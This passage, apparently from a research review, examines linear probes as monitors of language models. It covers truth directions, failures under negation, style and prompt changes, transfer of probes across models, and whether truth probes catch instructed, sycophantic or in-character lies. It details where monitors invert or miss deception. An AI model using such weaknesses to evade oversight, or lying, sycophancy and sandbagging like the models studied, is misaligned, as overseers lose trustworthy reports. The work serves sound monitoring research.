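Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured these directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The cosine between t_A and t_N was −0.415, so they pointed in partly opposite directions. A probe using t_A had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative sentences and 0.079 on negated ones. Adding t_A and t_N cancels t_P and leaves t_G, which scored 0.954 on negated sentences about facts held out from the fit. *Social Priors* (2026) used the same decomposition on a much larger model, Qwen3-32B, and reports that t_G separated true from false perfectly within each polarity.

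So it seems a probe can handle simple negation if its training data give enough weight to both affirmative and negated sentences. This may explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's extra training helped so little. For the test on negated facts, they added 550 negated sentences to about 16,000 mostly affirmative ones, so a probe could fit nearly all of its training data while getting negation wrong. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained a similar non-linear probe directly on negated sentences, using Llama 3.1 8B. It separated true from false about as well as a probe trained and tested on the original sentences, so the information needed to judge negated sentences was available, at least in that newer model.

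### The layer matters

Whether a probe's scores invert on new wording can depend on the layer it reads. Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using only affirmative sentences about cities. From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on new sentences of the same kind. On negated sentences, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, which means their rankings were almost completely reversed. Probes trained on the same data in the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence.

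They also measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations each of Bürger and colleagues' two directions explains. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about a third. By layer 16, t_G explained more and t_P's share was shrinking. This matches the calculation above, in which a probe inverts when t_P dominates.

Bürger and colleagues worked at layer 12, where the two directions happen to be equally strong. Poulis and colleagues therefore argue that the two-dimensional picture captures a transitional stage in the model's processing, not how models represent truth in general. In early layers, the activations mostly record something like whether the city and country match. The model then combines this with the negation, and in later layers a single direction accounts for most of the separation between true and false statements.

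The transition comes at different depths in different models. The near-total inversion that Vicidomini found was at layer 14 of 28. Vicidomini had chosen that layer using only affirmative sentences, which makes it easy to pick a bad layer because a probe that inverts on negations looks almost the same on affirmative sentences as one that doesn't.

The choice of layer may also have affected Bao and colleagues' earlier finding that probes transfer better to negated sentences in more capable models. They picked the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. For Llama 3.1 8B this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions in balance. Transfer might have succeeded on more topics a few layers later. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because transfer succeeded on every topic in the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter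 model at layer 33 of 80, a similar relative depth.

Training matters too. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that had gone through supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues. In each version, Laubrock trained a probe on simple affirmative statements about geography and tested it on negated ones. The results, converted here from another measure of sensitivity to AUROC, were:

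| Model | Base version | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.16 | 0.98 |

Probes trained on the negated statements themselves were perfect in both base models, so the models did represent whether a negated statement was true, but they used this information poorly when answering. The Apertus base model's answers tended to rate false negated statements as more likely to be true than true ones, and fine-tuning fixed this. To find where the improvement arose, Laubrock built hybrids with lower layers from the base model and upper layers from the fine-tuned one. Hybrids with 8 base layers still answered well, but the improvement was gone in those with 16.

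Poulis and colleagues' probes stopped inverting at roughly the layers in between, although in a different model. The hybrids show where the answers improved, but Laubrock didn't test whether the answers followed the probe's direction on individual statements. Still, the probe may have inverted on the base models because it tracked a signal that the models themselves were misusing.

The best layer depends on what the monitor has to judge, so using a late layer isn't a complete solution. In Poulis and colleagues' experiments, no single layer was best for every task. The truth of simple facts became readable in early to middle layers, and the truth of equations much later.

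### The prompt around a statement

Much of the research on truth directions gives the model a statement with no question or instruction, but a deployed assistant always has a prompt. Poulis and colleagues tested a small prompt change by putting "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, while still reading the activation at the last token.

For single, negated and paired facts, the probes trained with the question were almost at right angles to those trained without it. On the prompted versions of single and negated facts, probes trained on bare statements lost a lot of accuracy at some layers but stayed accurate at others, despite the large angle. This is possible because many different directions can separate two well-spaced groups of activations, so probes with dissimilar weights can still classify most statements the same way. The probes for counting cities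 lost accuracy more consistently, and the arithmetic probes lost only some of theirs.

Including the question with both training and test statements improved transfer from equations to simple facts. Probes trained on one-operation equations averaged 1.0 on the three kinds of simple facts, up from 0.96. Probes trained on two-operation equations, which had transferred weakly between bare statements, averaged 0.96. The question therefore harmed a probe trained without it, but brought the directions for arithmetic and facts closer together. Transfer to the harder counting tasks stayed poor with every prompt. The benefit also depends on the model, since in the two Gemma models it appeared mainly in transfer from counting tasks to simple facts.

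The question alone didn't cause the change. When Poulis and colleagues kept "Is the following correct?" but removed "Answer:", the directions were again very similar to those for bare statements. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop made little difference. When they kept the answer cue but replaced the question with four unrelated words, "Green table running bright", the directions also rotated, though by less, and transfer between tasks was similar to that for bare statements.

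A plausible explanation is that after a question and an answer cue, the model is about to output a verdict on the statement, so the activation at that point reflects that verdict. At the end of a bare sentence, the model is predicting whatever comes next, and the sentence's truth is one of many things that might affect the prediction. If so, developers could make monitors more consistent by adding the same question and cue to all the text they check. They would have to train the probe in that format, and each check would require some extra computation. Differently worded questions produced closely aligned directions, which suggests that the exact phrasing isn't critical.

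Other additions to the prompt do less harm. Bao and colleagues repeated their multiple-choice test with five worked examples before each question. In one version all five were correct, and in another the last three were wrong. The probes performed almost identically in both versions, so their output depended on the final answer rather than on falsehoods earlier in the text.

Deception probes can be more sensitive to context. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports that the instruction given to the model when the probe's training data was collected explains 70% of the probe's performance, far more than any other factor. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a probe from Cooney's work had an AUROC of 1.000 on lies and honest answers that Gemma 4 31B had written itself, but only 0.171 in a test that gave the model a persona and supplied its responses in advance.

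### Typos, word order and translation

When a probe fails on altered text, the model may have stopped representing the truth of the sentence clearly, or the probe may be using the wrong direction. Haller and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by retraining the probe on each altered version of the text. If the retrained probe also does badly, the original direction can't be the only problem.

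They tested ten models from four families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on Azaria and Mitchell's statements and three sets of question-answer pairs. They added typos or stray punctuation, negated the sentences, translated them into French and Spanish, or changed the word order to imitate Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). To measure how unusual the altered text was for a model, they used its perplexity. For a text of N tokens u_1 to u_N, this is

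PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(u_i | earlier tokens))

A model that gives each token in a text a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20 on that text. Higher perplexity means that the model gave the tokens lower probabilities on average. For the OLMo models, whose training data are public, Haller and colleagues confirmed that statements with high perplexity tend to contain word sequences that are rare in those data.

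On the original statements, the linear and non-linear probes for Llama 3.1 8B both had an AUROC of at least 0.96. Their AUROC fell as perplexity rose, and the same happened with the other datasets and models. Typos, punctuation and unusual word order all lowered AUROC roughly in proportion to how much they raised perplexity. The decline was just as steep on questions that the model answered correctly in their original form, so it can't be explained by the model not knowing the facts.

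These probes were trained on altered text, so a probe trained on clean text would probably do no better on it. More careful training on clean sentences can't recover a distinction that is blurred in the activations. Haller and colleagues conclude that models store knowledge in a brittle form, tied to how facts were phrased in their training data.

The evidence for brittle knowledge is weaker for some alterations than for others. A typo can remove the information needed to judge a sentence, since one wrong letter turns Iran into Iraq and a reader can't be sure which was meant. Changes in word order give better evidence because they keep all the words. The probes also read only the last token, so they would miss a signal at earlier tokens.

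Translation doesn't fit the general pattern, because it hardly changed perplexity but reduced the AUROC more, relative to that change, than the other alterations did. Haller and colleagues suggest that representations of truth can degrade even when the text is not unusual for the model. Translation errors might account for some of the drop, since a mistranslated statement can end up with the wrong label. Either way, an operator can't rely on low perplexity as a sign that a probe will work.

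Larger models don't necessarily have sturdier representations. With the non-linear probe, the 70-billion-parameter Llama had the steepest decline of all the models and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 the shallowest. Bao and colleagues' results on negation would suggest the opposite. Switching to a black-box method wouldn't have avoided the problem. Haller and colleagues also asked the models whether each statement was true and compared the probabilities of the two answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, this measure declined faster than either probe.

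### Changes of style

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tests probes on answers that a model writes, rather than statements that it reads, using four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. System prompts told the models to answer factual questions either honestly or with deliberate falsehoods, and linear probes learned to distinguish the two conditions. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on ordinary text, but their performance collapsed when the style changed.

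A summary of *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* lists the eight styles as pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, formal academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic. It also gives average scores for two of the models. The last row covers only the four styles absent from the augmented training data.

| Probe and test | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary text, tested on all eight styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
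| Trained on ordinary text and four styles, tested on the other four | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The probe could have averaged 0.485 by performing at chance in every style, or by working in some styles and giving inverted scores in others. In the second case, the average would hide the most dangerous failures.

The recovery with more varied training data is more informative. The probe came close to its original performance on the four test styles without training on any of them, so the activations must have held a usable signal in those styles all along. The larger model's apparent fragility also disappeared, which is why the paper attributes it to narrow training data and not to size. A probe trained on only one style can use features that mark deception in that style alone, much as a probe trained on affirmative sentences can use t_P. Adding several styles makes such features less useful, so the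 probe has to rely on features that hold across styles.

Training on four styles was enough for the probe to work on four others, but all eight were changes of tone that the experimenters had chosen in advance. Nobody knows whether the same training would keep a probe working in a new language or on a different kind of prompt. The labels were also based on whether the model was told to lie or be honest, so the probe may have become better at recognising that instruction in any style without becoming better at recognising when a model lies without being told to.

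## Can a probe be moved from one model to another?

A probe's weights fail on an unrelated model unless someone first maps one model's activations onto the other's. They often keep working on a successor that developers have trained from the original model. "The probe transfers across models" can therefore mean several things, and each asks something different of an operator who replaces a model:

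| Claim | What the operator does with the new model |
|---|---|
| The weights transfer | Applies the old probe unchanged |
| The weights transfer after alignment | Runs both models on the same unlabelled texts, uses the activations to relate the two spaces, then applies the old probe |
| The recipe transfers | Collects labelled failures and fits a new probe in the same way |
| An observer works | Has a second model read the new model's text, and probes the second model |

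Evidence for one claim has little bearing on the others. An observer can succeed even if the two models have nothing in common internally, because it does not use the new model's activations.

### Why the weights alone fail

A probe doesn't fit a model whose layers have a different size from those it was trained on. Qwen2.5 3B has 2,048 numbers per token at each layer and Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096, so a probe trained on one has the wrong number of weights for the other. Equal sizes don't help much, because nothing in training determines which number carries which information.

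The toy probe from the first section had w = (2, −1) and b = −1, and gave the activation (1.5, 0.5) a failure probability of 0.82. Suppose a second model stores the same information with the two coordinates swapped. Its activation is (0.5, 1.5), so w·h + b = 1 − 1.5 − 1 = −1.5, and the probability drops to 0.18. Swapping the probe's weights as well would bring it back to 0.82. The difference between real models is more like a rotation of thousands of coordinates, plus some distortion.

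Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved probes unchanged between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same width and number of layers. The moved probes performed at chance.

### Successors of the same model

Further training starts from the original model's weights, so a successor's activations keep roughly the same coordinates. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones. The prompts came from XSTest, which pairs questions that share alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on another model's written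 reasoning.

In the successor models, the direction between safe and unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. This is largely because a probe uses only the part of an activation that lies along its weights. After a rotation by θ, it still captures a fraction cos θ of the separation between the classes. That fraction is 0.96 at 17° and 0.82 at 35°, which is usually enough to tell the classes apart.

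*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports more pessimistic results from 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, layer and update. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning with small add-on weights lowered it by that much in 43% of cases, and fine-tuning a quantised model did so in 54%.

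How well Duan's probes transferred varied with what they detected. Across all updates, probes for personal information had large drops in 57% of cases, but those trained on XSTest had them in only 8%. Tsatsos also used XSTest, so the choice of target may explain much of why that result was better. Reuse isn't always safe even between a base model and its chat version. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that Das and Fioretto's probes lost accuracy at most layers when moved this way from Qwen2.5-7B.

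All of these probes classify prompts. The evidence that truth probes transfer is fairly encouraging. Du (2025) found in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* that the truth direction was very similar before and after post-training, but the refusal direction was not. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports on 30 versions of a model, each fine-tuned to play a different persona. Truth probes refitted in these versions had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the original probe.

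The token position a probe reads may also matter. Laubrock trained probes on base models to detect a text's authorship, then applied them to the post-trained versions. The probes transferred well at the tokens of the text itself, but only partly at the position where the model forms its answer. If truth probes transfer the same way, a monitor that reads the answer position needs rechecking after every round of training.

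### Mapping one activation space onto another

Bakker and Louizos get around mismatched coordinates by describing each activation through its relation to a shared set of examples, called anchors. Both models process the same 300 or 600 anchors. For a new input, the method computes the angle between its activation h and each anchor's activation a,

s(h, a) = arccos(h·a / (|h||a|))

and the probe reads this list of angles instead of h. Rotating a whole activation space leaves every angle unchanged. The list also has the same length for every model, and the anchors need no labels. The main version joins the activations from all layers before computing the angles, so nobody has to decide which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of the other.

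Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, instead look for the rotation R that best carries one model's activations a_i onto the other's b_i for 600 neutral sentences, by minimising

Σ |R a_i − b_i|²

They then rotate the probe too, using Rw instead of w on the new model. The table compares probes trained on the target model with probes moved from another model. Alpman and Altun's figures are for difference-of-means probes.

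| What the probe predicts | Study | Trained on target | Moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, MMLU | Bakker and Louizos | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | Bakker and Louizos | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Whether a maths solution will be right | Bakker and Louizos | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Unsafe prompt, XSTest | Alpman and Altun | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| True answer, TruthfulQA | Alpman and Altun | 0.87 | 0.82 |
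| Changing an answer to suit the user | Alpman and Altun | 0.78 | 0.71 |

These probes perform impressively given that they were trained without any labels from the model they monitor. Independently trained models may therefore arrange some of the same information in similar ways. But a probe for correct maths solutions might partly detect how hard the problem is. Since difficulty is much the same for every model, that signal would transfer even if the models shared no representation of error.

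Better alignment can't remove one difficulty in the sycophancy result. Alpman and Altun's labels recorded whether a particular model changed its answer to match the user's bias, and different models do so on different prompts. This disagreement accounted for 98% of the moved probe's loss on a shared subset of prompts that pushed against the models' answers. Over all 300 prompts, however, about two-thirds of the loss came from the direction itself. Logistic probes lost more, falling from 0.82 to 0.62. The test covered only 32 claims, so the exact split isn't very reliable.

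Transfer can also fail when the new model clearly has the information the probe needs. Bakker and Louizos's maths probes scored 0.52 when moved to GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model's own activations scored about 0.79. On TruthfulQA, most of the loss came from moving probes to one model, Llama 3.2 3B. A probe trained on that model worked well, but every probe moved to it scored near chance. An operator with no labels for the new model would have no direct way to notice either failure.

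#### Better fits and worse transfer

Alpman and Altun tried several more flexible maps, including neural networks. All of them matched the neutral sentences more closely than the rotation did but transferred probes less well, even with 20,000 sentences to learn from. A rotation preserves every direction, whereas a flexible map concentrates on the directions in which neutral sentences vary most and shrinks the rest, which hold some of the information a truth probe needs.

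The covariance correction from the first section can also make a probe transfer less well. With the correction almost fully applied, a TruthfulQA probe scored 0.85 on its own model but only 0.60 when moved to another. The plain difference of means scored 0.87 and 0.82. The correction gives extra weight to directions with little variance, and those directions match poorly between models. Tuning a probe for accuracy on its original model can therefore make it work less well on another.

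Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained a network that reconstructs each layer of one model from a mixture of another's layers. Across 42 ordered pairs of models, it reconstructed activations better than earlier methods. Probes for hallucinated TriviaQA answers scored 0.66 to 0.69 after being moved with this network, compared with 0.55 to 0.66 with the other maps the researchers tried. This is an improvement, but still far from a dependable monitor.

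#### Moving a deception probe

Fewer studies have tested this directly on lies. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) told three small models from different families to lie about 24 facts as part of a role-play, and used 48 anchors to move probes between the models. The moved probes had an average AUROC of 0.933, which fell to 0.821 when the test lies also came from a different kind of prompt, a bluffing game.

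The role-play prompts were longer than the honest ones, so Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to equal length. Transfer between Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 remained high, at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen2.5 to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, which means the probe's predictions were almost completely inverted. The filler had an unusually strong effect on Phi-3's activations, and Nyoma leaves open whether prompt length or the padding itself caused the inversion. The high average transfer score is therefore weak evidence for a shared representation of deceit, particularly since the models were prompted to lie in every deceptive example.

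### The same recipe in a new model

Fitting a new probe on each model avoids having to match the models' internal coordinates, but it requires new labels. This seems to work for hallucinations. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model with web search to label invented names, dates and citations in long answers, then trained probes on those labels. The probes consistently beat uncertainty measures in four model families. In Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy.

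Results for lies have been much less consistent. In July 2026, 19 teams competed to detect lies told by three model families, in a contest run by Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric. A response counted as a lie if it contradicted the model's consistent belief. EleutherAI, a research group that took part, published the AUROC of the organisers' baselines on the two validation sets, Iris and Notus:

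| Baseline | Set | Nemotron 3 Super | Qwen 3.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | Iris | 0.475 | 0.950 | 0.812 |
| Follow-up probe | Iris | 0.479 | 0.989 | 0.753 |
| Language model judging the text | Iris | 0.970 | 0.964 | 0.949 |
| Mean probe | Notus | 0.548 | 0.617 | 0.464 |
| Follow-up probe | Notus | 0.507 | 0.480 | 0.583 |
| Language model judging the text | Notus | 0.611 | 0.526 | 0.530 |

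On Iris, the same recipe was excellent for Qwen and no better than guessing for Nemotron. A judge with access only to the text caught Nemotron's lies as easily as Qwen's, so Nemotron's lies weren't unusually subtle. The training data may explain part of the gap. Of the 23 development datasets that EleutherAI lists, 19 came from Qwen models, three from Gemma and one from Nemotron. A developer who had tested the recipe only on Qwen would have been badly misled about Gemma and Nemotron. Qwen's advantage also mostly disappeared on Notus, so a good result on one set of lies doesn't establish that the recipe suits even the model it was tested on.

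Post-training a model can change which failures a probe detects, even when the probe is refitted afterwards. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted separate probes to base and chat versions of Llama, using four types of true and false statements (definitions, empirical facts, logic and fiction). They then tested the probes on sycophantic lies told to users who claimed expertise.

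| Llama model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The probe's weights didn't move between models here, so mismatched coordinates can't explain the drop. The directions for factual truth and for sycophantic lying were less alike in the chat models, and Qwen models showed a similar pattern. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, although the comparison can't show causation. A transfer test on the base model would overstate how well the probe covers sycophancy in the chat model that people use, and even 0.74 is poor for a monitor.

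### Reading another model's text

An observer model avoids both the mapping and the refitting. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, used one to check answers that are supposed to rely on a supplied passage. The observer processes the passage, the question and the finished answer. A logistic regression then uses the observer's average middle-layer activation over the answer's tokens to predict whether the answer contains anything the passage doesn't support. They trained the regression on 15,090 answers from six models, including GPT-4, whose activations outsiders can't access.

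AUROC on the test answers was 0.879 to 0.894 across four observers. The best figure falls to 0.857 when AUROC is calculated for each of the six writers and then averaged, because some writers hallucinate far more often than others, which makes their pooled answers easier to rank. Asking the observers directly whether the answer contained unsupported material worked much worse, with an AUROC of 0.418 to 0.728.

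All six writers appeared in the training data, so Rathmayr and colleagues refitted the probe with one writer left out at a time:

- With the amount of training data held constant, leaving a writer out changed average AUROC by +0.002 to +0.004. The other five writers' answers to the same test prompts were still in the training data, though.
- With those prompts removed as well, the average change was −0.003, and individual writers ranged from −0.018 to +0.013.
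- A further control kept the writer in and varied only the amount of training data from the others. This changed AUROC by 0.001, so a change in the data mix wasn't hiding a large loss.

Rathmayr and colleagues estimate that a probe's performance drops by no more than about 0.02 when it reads text written by an unfamiliar model. All six models that wrote the text date from 2023, and newer models may make different mistakes.

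Changing the dataset lowered scores more. On HaluEval, a separate collection, the probes scored 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summarisation. The training data contained no dialogue, which probably explains the weak dialogue scores. It did include summaries, yet the probes scored 0.10 to 0.17 lower on HaluEval's summaries than on those from the original collection. Who wrote the text therefore has little effect on the observer probe's performance, but the kind of text still matters.

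Other observers have done similarly well. Obeso and colleagues' probes lost only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC when used on another model's text. Singh and Paudel (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, compared seven observers, the largest eighteen times the size of the smallest, and found that their AUROCs differed by at most 2.3 percentage points. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, found that an observer could locate the start of a hallucination at least as well as the model that wrote it, even when the observer was smaller.

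If a smaller model can detect hallucinations by reading another model's text, the writer's own activations may add little for these errors, since the text and some general knowledge are enough. That makes observers a practical choice for detecting hallucinations. But the monitor reads only the observer's activations, so it is a black-box monitor of the writer and has to infer from the text what the writer represents as true.

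One language model can sometimes guess better than chance whether another is misreporting what it knows. EleutherAI gave language-model judges 120 trivia questions, each followed by the same statement that Gemma 3 27B didn't know the answer. The statement was false for half of the questions, which Gemma had consistently answered correctly. The judges picked these out with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently by using their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew. Among questions where a judge's own knowledge was the same, its performance was indistinguishable from chance. This shortcut works for facts that most models know, but it wouldn't reveal a hidden goal that only one model has.

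## Can a probe trained on falsehoods and mistakes detect lying?

A probe trained on true and false statements can detect some kinds of lies but misses others almost completely. Researchers have hardly tested whether a probe trained on a model's own mistakes can detect lies, and there is less reason to expect it to.

### What each probe should detect

In the first section's example, a model knows Australia's capital is Canberra but tells a user it is Sydney. If the model still represents the sentence as false while writing it, a truth probe should flag the lie even though it wasn't trained on lies. We have no such reason to expect an uncertainty probe to flag it, because the model isn't in doubt about the capital. The table shows the score each probe should give if it tracks exactly what its name suggests. A high score means a likely failure.

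| What the model says | Truth probe | Uncertainty probe |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer that it is sure of | Low | Low |
| A wrong guess | Middling | High |
| A lie about something it knows well | High | Low |
| A true statement that misleads | Low | Low |

A correctness probe is harder to predict because it may have learned to detect doubt, hard questions or a faint representation of falsehood. Only the last would help it detect a confident lie.

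An uncertainty probe might still catch some lies by accident. A question has many false answers, so a model told to lie about Australia's capital might say Sydney in one sample and Melbourne in the next. Its semantic entropy would then be high, even if it always answers Canberra when it isn't told to lie. If it gave the same false answer every time, its semantic entropy would be zero. This follows from the definition of semantic entropy and is not an experimental result.

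The truth probe's score should depend on what the model believes, which can differ from the facts. Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that a model can say something true while believing it is false. If a model wrongly believes that Australia's capital is Sydney and says "Canberra" to deceive someone, it has lied, even though its answer matches the answer key. They accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: the conversation clearly establishes it, the model asserts it when no longer under pressure to say otherwise, or the model could not have done well in training without learning it.

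### Whether the truth survives the lie

The argument for truth probes depends on the assumption that a lying model still represents its statement as false. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that produce lies. They told Llama 3.1 8B to lie in response to questions it almost always answered correctly when asked normally. They then switched off the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, whose removal reduced lying most. Switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 heads reduced false answers to about the rate of its ordinary mistakes.

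So the model still had the knowledge it needed to answer truthfully. But some of those heads may carry the instruction to lie, so that removing them turns the prompt back into an ordinary question. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the activations represent a sentence as false while the model is asserting it, which a truth probe needs. It does suggest that instructed lies depend on components that aren't involved in ordinary mistakes, which is a reason to doubt that an error probe would detect those lies.

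In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge factual statements as "True" or "False" under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. The deceptive instruction cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on simple affirmative statements from 97% under the neutral prompt to 10%. Linear probes on the model's activations could predict its output under all three instructions and did best around layer 14 of 32. Long and colleagues conclude that the model keeps the factual signal and that later layers change which word it produces.

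The probes alone can't support that conclusion, because Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each instruction, with the model's instructed output as the label. If a model always lies, its output is the truth reversed. A probe could predict that output by reading the truth and reversing it, or by reading the word the model is about to write. To distinguish these two possibilities, the researchers would have needed to train a probe under the truthful instruction and apply it unchanged under the deceptive one.

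They also used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In Llama, the features active under truthful and deceptive instructions diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16, while those under truthful and neutral instructions stayed similar throughout. A few features were active almost exclusively under one instruction. The instructions did change the model's internal state, but the change may partly reflect the prompt's wording, since only the deceptive prompt describes the model as dishonest and asks for an incorrect assessment. A detector built on these features could recognise instructions to lie but miss lies the model tells without being instructed to.

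### From five kinds of truth to lies

The most direct test of transfer from falsehoods to lies is in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Ying and colleagues built training sets for five types of truth:

- **Definitional:** "A triangle has three sides"
- **Empirical:** "Water boils at 100°C at sea level"
- **Logical:** "99 < 100"
- **Fictional:** "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- **Ethical:** whether an action, such as telling a jury the correct information, is wrong

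The first four sets each contain about 1,200 claims, half of them false. A language model generated the claims, and the researchers removed poor or ambiguous ones. In each example, the user asks for a fact and the assistant replies with a claim from the dataset. The ethical set has 4,000 short descriptions of actions, each followed by the assistant's verdict. All the replies are off-policy, although they appear in the model's own turn.

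The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, with logistic regression on layer 33 activations averaged over the reply. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own type of truth, and the five probes transferred well to one another's types. For example, the definitional probe scored 0.99 on empirical claims. Ying and colleagues chose the layer and type of probe for good transfer between these sets, so the figures may be slightly too high.

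They then tested the probes on lies the model itself had produced in scenarios from earlier research, which involved insider trading, sandbagging and role-play. The probes transferred for some combinations of truth type and scenario but not others. They scored only about 0.55 on two new datasets, one for sycophantic lies and one for "expectation-inverted" lies.

#### Sycophantic lies

To build the sycophancy dataset, Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions about science and mathematics and recorded its answers. They then repeated the questions, adding the user's preferred answer and a short biography of the user, who might be a Stanford physics professor. If the model had originally chosen A but now agreed with the professor that the answer was D, its new answer counted as a lie. In the matching honest example, the same professor preferred A and the model again chose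 A. The model agreed with the user in both cases, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting agreement.

An AUROC of 0.55 might mean that the probe fails to detect lies here, or that many of these answers aren't lies. A physics professor's preference for D is reasonable evidence that D is correct, so a model that switches to D may not be lying. The model switched in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when it had been confident or correct at first, which supports this explanation. However, Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions the model had first answered correctly, and when they kept only answers to which it had given a probability above one half.

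A probe trained on the sycophancy dataset scored above 0.95, so the activations differ between answers the model chose independently and answers it adopted from the user. That doesn't establish what the model believes after switching, since a person persuaded by an expert also remembers having thought otherwise. Whatever the model believes, a monitor that uses a probe trained on factual truth misses most of the switches.

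A probe trained on all the domains together performed well on each of them, including sycophancy. The model's activations therefore contain a usable signal for every domain, and the poor transfer comes from what a probe learns when it is trained only on factual statements. But the joint training data included sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, so this result doesn't show that a probe trained only on falsehoods can detect them.

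### When a true statement counts as a lie

The expectation-inverted dataset uses true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell. Before each one, a prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Ying and colleagues label the true statements as lies because the user has asked for falsehoods, so a true statement violates the user's expectation.

Many people would reject this label. If a lie is an assertion that the model believes to be false, "Paris is in France" isn't a lie even when someone asked for a false statement, because the model has no belief that contradicts it. The false statements fit this definition better.

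Swapping the labels changes the truth probes' score from about 0.55 to about 0.45, which is still a failure. The probes reliably tracked neither literal truth, which would have given a score of 0 under the original labels, nor the user's expectation, which would have given a score of 1.

Swapping the labels matters more for transfer in the other direction. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted dataset scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth. Swapping its training labels reverses the sign of its weights and raises the score to about 0.72, so the apparent inversion becomes moderately successful transfer. Under either labelling, truth probes stop working when the prompt asks for pretence.

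One could also argue that the dataset contains no lies of either kind, because the user has openly asked for a performance and nobody is deceived. If so, the dataset tests only whether a probe can still detect literal truth during role-play.

#### Falsehoods told in character

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski and colleagues use a label that avoids some of these problems. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as its default assistant, whatever character it is playing. They chose this definition because a falsehood misinforms the user whether or not the model said it in character. They had models answer questions as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a Ptolemaic astronomer who denies that the Earth orbits the Sun, and kept only questions that the default assistant answered correctly.

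They tested two probes trained on the same true and false statements, both affirmative and negated. One was trained on activations from the bare statements, and the other on activations from the token that ends an assistant's reply, where each statement was the reply to a request for a fact. The table gives their AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test | Bare statements | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| True answers from the assistant, false ones in character | 0.628 | 0.899 |
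| Both answers placed after the character prompt | 0.607 | 0.885 |
| Correct answer breaks a formatting instruction, wrong one follows it | 0.070 | 0.105 |

The probe trained in chat format detected most of the falsehoods told in character, even though its training data contained no lies told by the model. So part of the apparent gap between falsehood and lying comes from the difference between bare text and conversation. The second row is better evidence than the first because a probe can't succeed there by recognising the character prompt.

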